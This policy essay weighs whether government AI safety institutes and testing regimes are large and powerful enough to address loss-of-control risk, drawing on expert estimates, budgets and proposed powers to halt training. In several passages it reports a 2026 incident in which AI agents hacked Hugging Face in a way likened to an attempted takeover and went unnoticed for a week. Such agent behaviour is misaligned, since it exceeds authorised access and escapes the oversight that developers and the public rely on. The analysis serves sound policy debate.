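An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer can vary. Suppose a government values each life saved at $1 million, and a loss-of-control catastrophe would kill everyone in a country of 70 million people, about the population of Britain. Suppose also that a programme costs $80 million a year, close to AISI's budget, and over ten years reduces the risk by 1% of its initial level.

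| Risk over ten years | Lives saved on average | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70,000 | $70 billion | $800 million |
| 1% | 7,000 | $7 billion | $800 million |
| 0.1% | 700 | $700 million | $800 million |
| 0.001% | 7 | $7 million | $800 million |

The programme breaks even if the risk is about 0.11%, or roughly one in 900. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should think the programme far too small, and someone who puts it at one in 100,000 should look to AISI's work on misuse to justify the spending. The assumed effectiveness matters just as much. If the programme removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, it would break even at a risk of about 11%, and even a fairly worried person might prefer to spend the money on something else.

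#### The case that it is far too little

Several people who have worked on the problem put the risk at 10% or more. That is far above the 0.11% at which the programme breaks even, but not clearly above the 11% it would need to break even if it were much less effective. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

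Paul Christiano was head of safety at the American testing centre from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. In lectures published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would expect "something like a coin flip". He also said that no quantitative model supports 10%, 50% or any other number, and that every estimate, high or low, is somebody's subjective opinion.

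People who estimate a lower risk than Christiano does can still think the programmes are too small. In 2023 Aschenbrenner put the risk at only about 5% over 20 years, but in the essay on his site, For Our Posterity, he called for billion-dollar efforts on the scale of the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. All the programmes in the narrow count together come to between a tenth and a fifth of one such effort each year.

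Critics also compare safety budgets with investment in AI itself. Chatham House puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion, and the upper end of the narrow count is less than 0.2% of that. The comparison proves little, because most AI investment buys computers, and a safety institute can test a model for deception without building a comparable data centre.

Spending may also be the wrong measure. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the risk of takeover is about 45% if the world's efforts stay at about today's level. He put it at about 7% with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown, though he now expects a smaller reduction. If he is even roughly right, doubling AISI's budget would reduce the risk much less than a treaty would.

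#### The case that it is enough, or aimed at the wrong danger

Sceptics think that AI creates real risks but that governments can handle most of them by adapting what they already do. O'Shaughnessy (2023) says in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that the risks and their solutions are often "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Sridhar, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, worries that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from more pressing harms. Bryson (2026) expects no sudden leap in AI within six months, and in *AI will not "launch" again* she lists dangers she considers more urgent, including threats to elections, war, climate change and extreme inequality. On this view, a government that moved billions into research on loss of control would be neglecting people already being harmed.

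Whether a programme is large enough also depends on how soon AGI arrives. A reply in Lawfare to Aschenbrenner's later prediction of AGI by 2027 pointed out that an extra decade would allow a decade of progress on alignment and on trust between governments. It cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating complex knowledge work by 2060. Those forecasts look too slow after the progress of 2026, but a programme that is too small for a three-year deadline may still be about right for a thirty-year one.

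The incidents of 2026 make it hard to call loss of control purely hypothetical, but they don't show how large the risk of catastrophe is. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. A sceptic can reply that those two missing steps are the whole difference between a break-in and humans losing control. They disagree about whether better models trained in the same way will take those steps, and nobody has a test that settles the question.

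Whatever the answer, there is a case for building up these bodies. The policy essay *Radical Optionality* argues that institutions take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty may run out of time to prepare. This supports hiring and training testers now, but it doesn't establish how much to spend. It also applies more strongly to an American centre of about 30 people than to AISI.

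#### The case for voluntary testing

The British and American governments have so far kept the testing of frontier models voluntary, and there is a reasonable argument for this. Companies show AISI unreleased models because they find its work useful, and they fix some of the flaws it finds. If the law required testing, companies might do only the minimum and involve many lawyers. Rules written for today's models may also suit next year's badly, as *Radical Optionality* acknowledges.

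The weakness of voluntary testing is that a company can stop cooperating when it expects an unfavourable result. AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without their evaluations, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a reprint of the AP article. In the same article, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role would remain for government testing if companies are also encouraged to run or hire their own evaluators. Ten members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to their leaders in September that "we cannot rely on what are clearly risky testing protocols" and companies' own choice of which incidents to report. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) quotes the letter, which noted that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

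Voluntary testing has worked well for finding flaws that companies want to fix, but it has not yet proved able to stop a company from releasing a valuable model.

### Whether any of them could stop a dangerous system

This version is false only if a government has the power to stop a dangerous system and has given some sign that it would use that power. Power over products is not enough if the danger comes before release. According to Bilge, OpenAI staff said at a security conference that many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were still in training. A regulator could have banned the finished product without preventing the attack.

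| Government | Can it restrict a model's availability? | Can it halt training? | Sign of intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, through export controls | No AI-specific power | Blocked two models in 2026, but rejects licensing |
| EU | Yes, under the AI Act | Doubtful, because the Act exempts research before release | Has raised the possibility of recalls |
| China | Yes, for public services that need registration | No specific power known | Xi has called for AI to remain under human control |
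| Britain | No specific power over frontier models | No specific power | Relies on voluntary access |

The claim is too strong when applied to AI products. Within months of the article in The Progressive, the American government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline for nineteen days. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. But Transformer describes the decision to take Mythos and Fable offline as the result of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, so it is weak evidence that the government has a settled policy for the next dangerous model.

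As of December 2026, the claim appears to be true of training. No major government is known to have both a specific power to halt a training run and a declared intention to use it. A government might be able to halt a run in an emergency under some general law, and the Chinese government could probably stop a Chinese company without a new statute, but neither has been tried on a frontier model. OpenAI itself chose to make the pause that Bilge describes, two weeks without reinforcement learning on models it meant to release. A power to halt training would also be useful only if someone noticed the danger in time, which OpenAI itself failed to do in July.

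Some politicians want stronger controls on advanced AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down or suspend their models, according to TheWrap. In Britain, more than a hundred parliamentarians have backed a ControlAI statement that calls superintelligent AI a national security threat, but a member of the group admits in The Spectator Australia that "Downing Street has not yet caught up".

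### The argument from competition with China

The US administration's main reason for avoiding heavier oversight is that it would slow American companies and let China take the lead. When AP asked about the testing centre, the White House said President Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the same argument in more detail against the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI development. TheWrap reports that the foundation called the bill a "profound mistake", arguing that China would continue development and gain a decisive lead in the most important technology of the coming decades, while the underlying risks would remain.

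An earlier proposal, in a 2024 report by the firm Gladstone, was to require companies to get government permission to train models above certain thresholds of computing power. Hot Air's *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* (2024) raised the same objection, arguing that China and Russia would ignore such limits if they saw an advantage in AI, so America would restrain only itself.

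This is a strong argument against a pause by one country. Yudkowsky and Soares reject its premise that somebody can win, because if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. So the dispute depends on how likely it is that the leading country could control what it built. A lead would be very valuable if it could, but otherwise would only make the disaster happen sooner.

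Many supporters of a ban also want other countries to join it, so the objection about China doesn't fully answer them. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* gives the sceptical reply that fear of falling behind would break any pause the two powers agreed to. The planned incident channel and China's draft export controls show some willingness to deal with dangerous AI, but neither would limit what Chinese companies train at home.

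The argument is much weaker against ordinary testing. Thirty days of government access before a release is a small burden on a company, and hiring more people at the American centre would not slow a training run. The administration asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget, so it evidently doesn't think every increase in oversight helps China.
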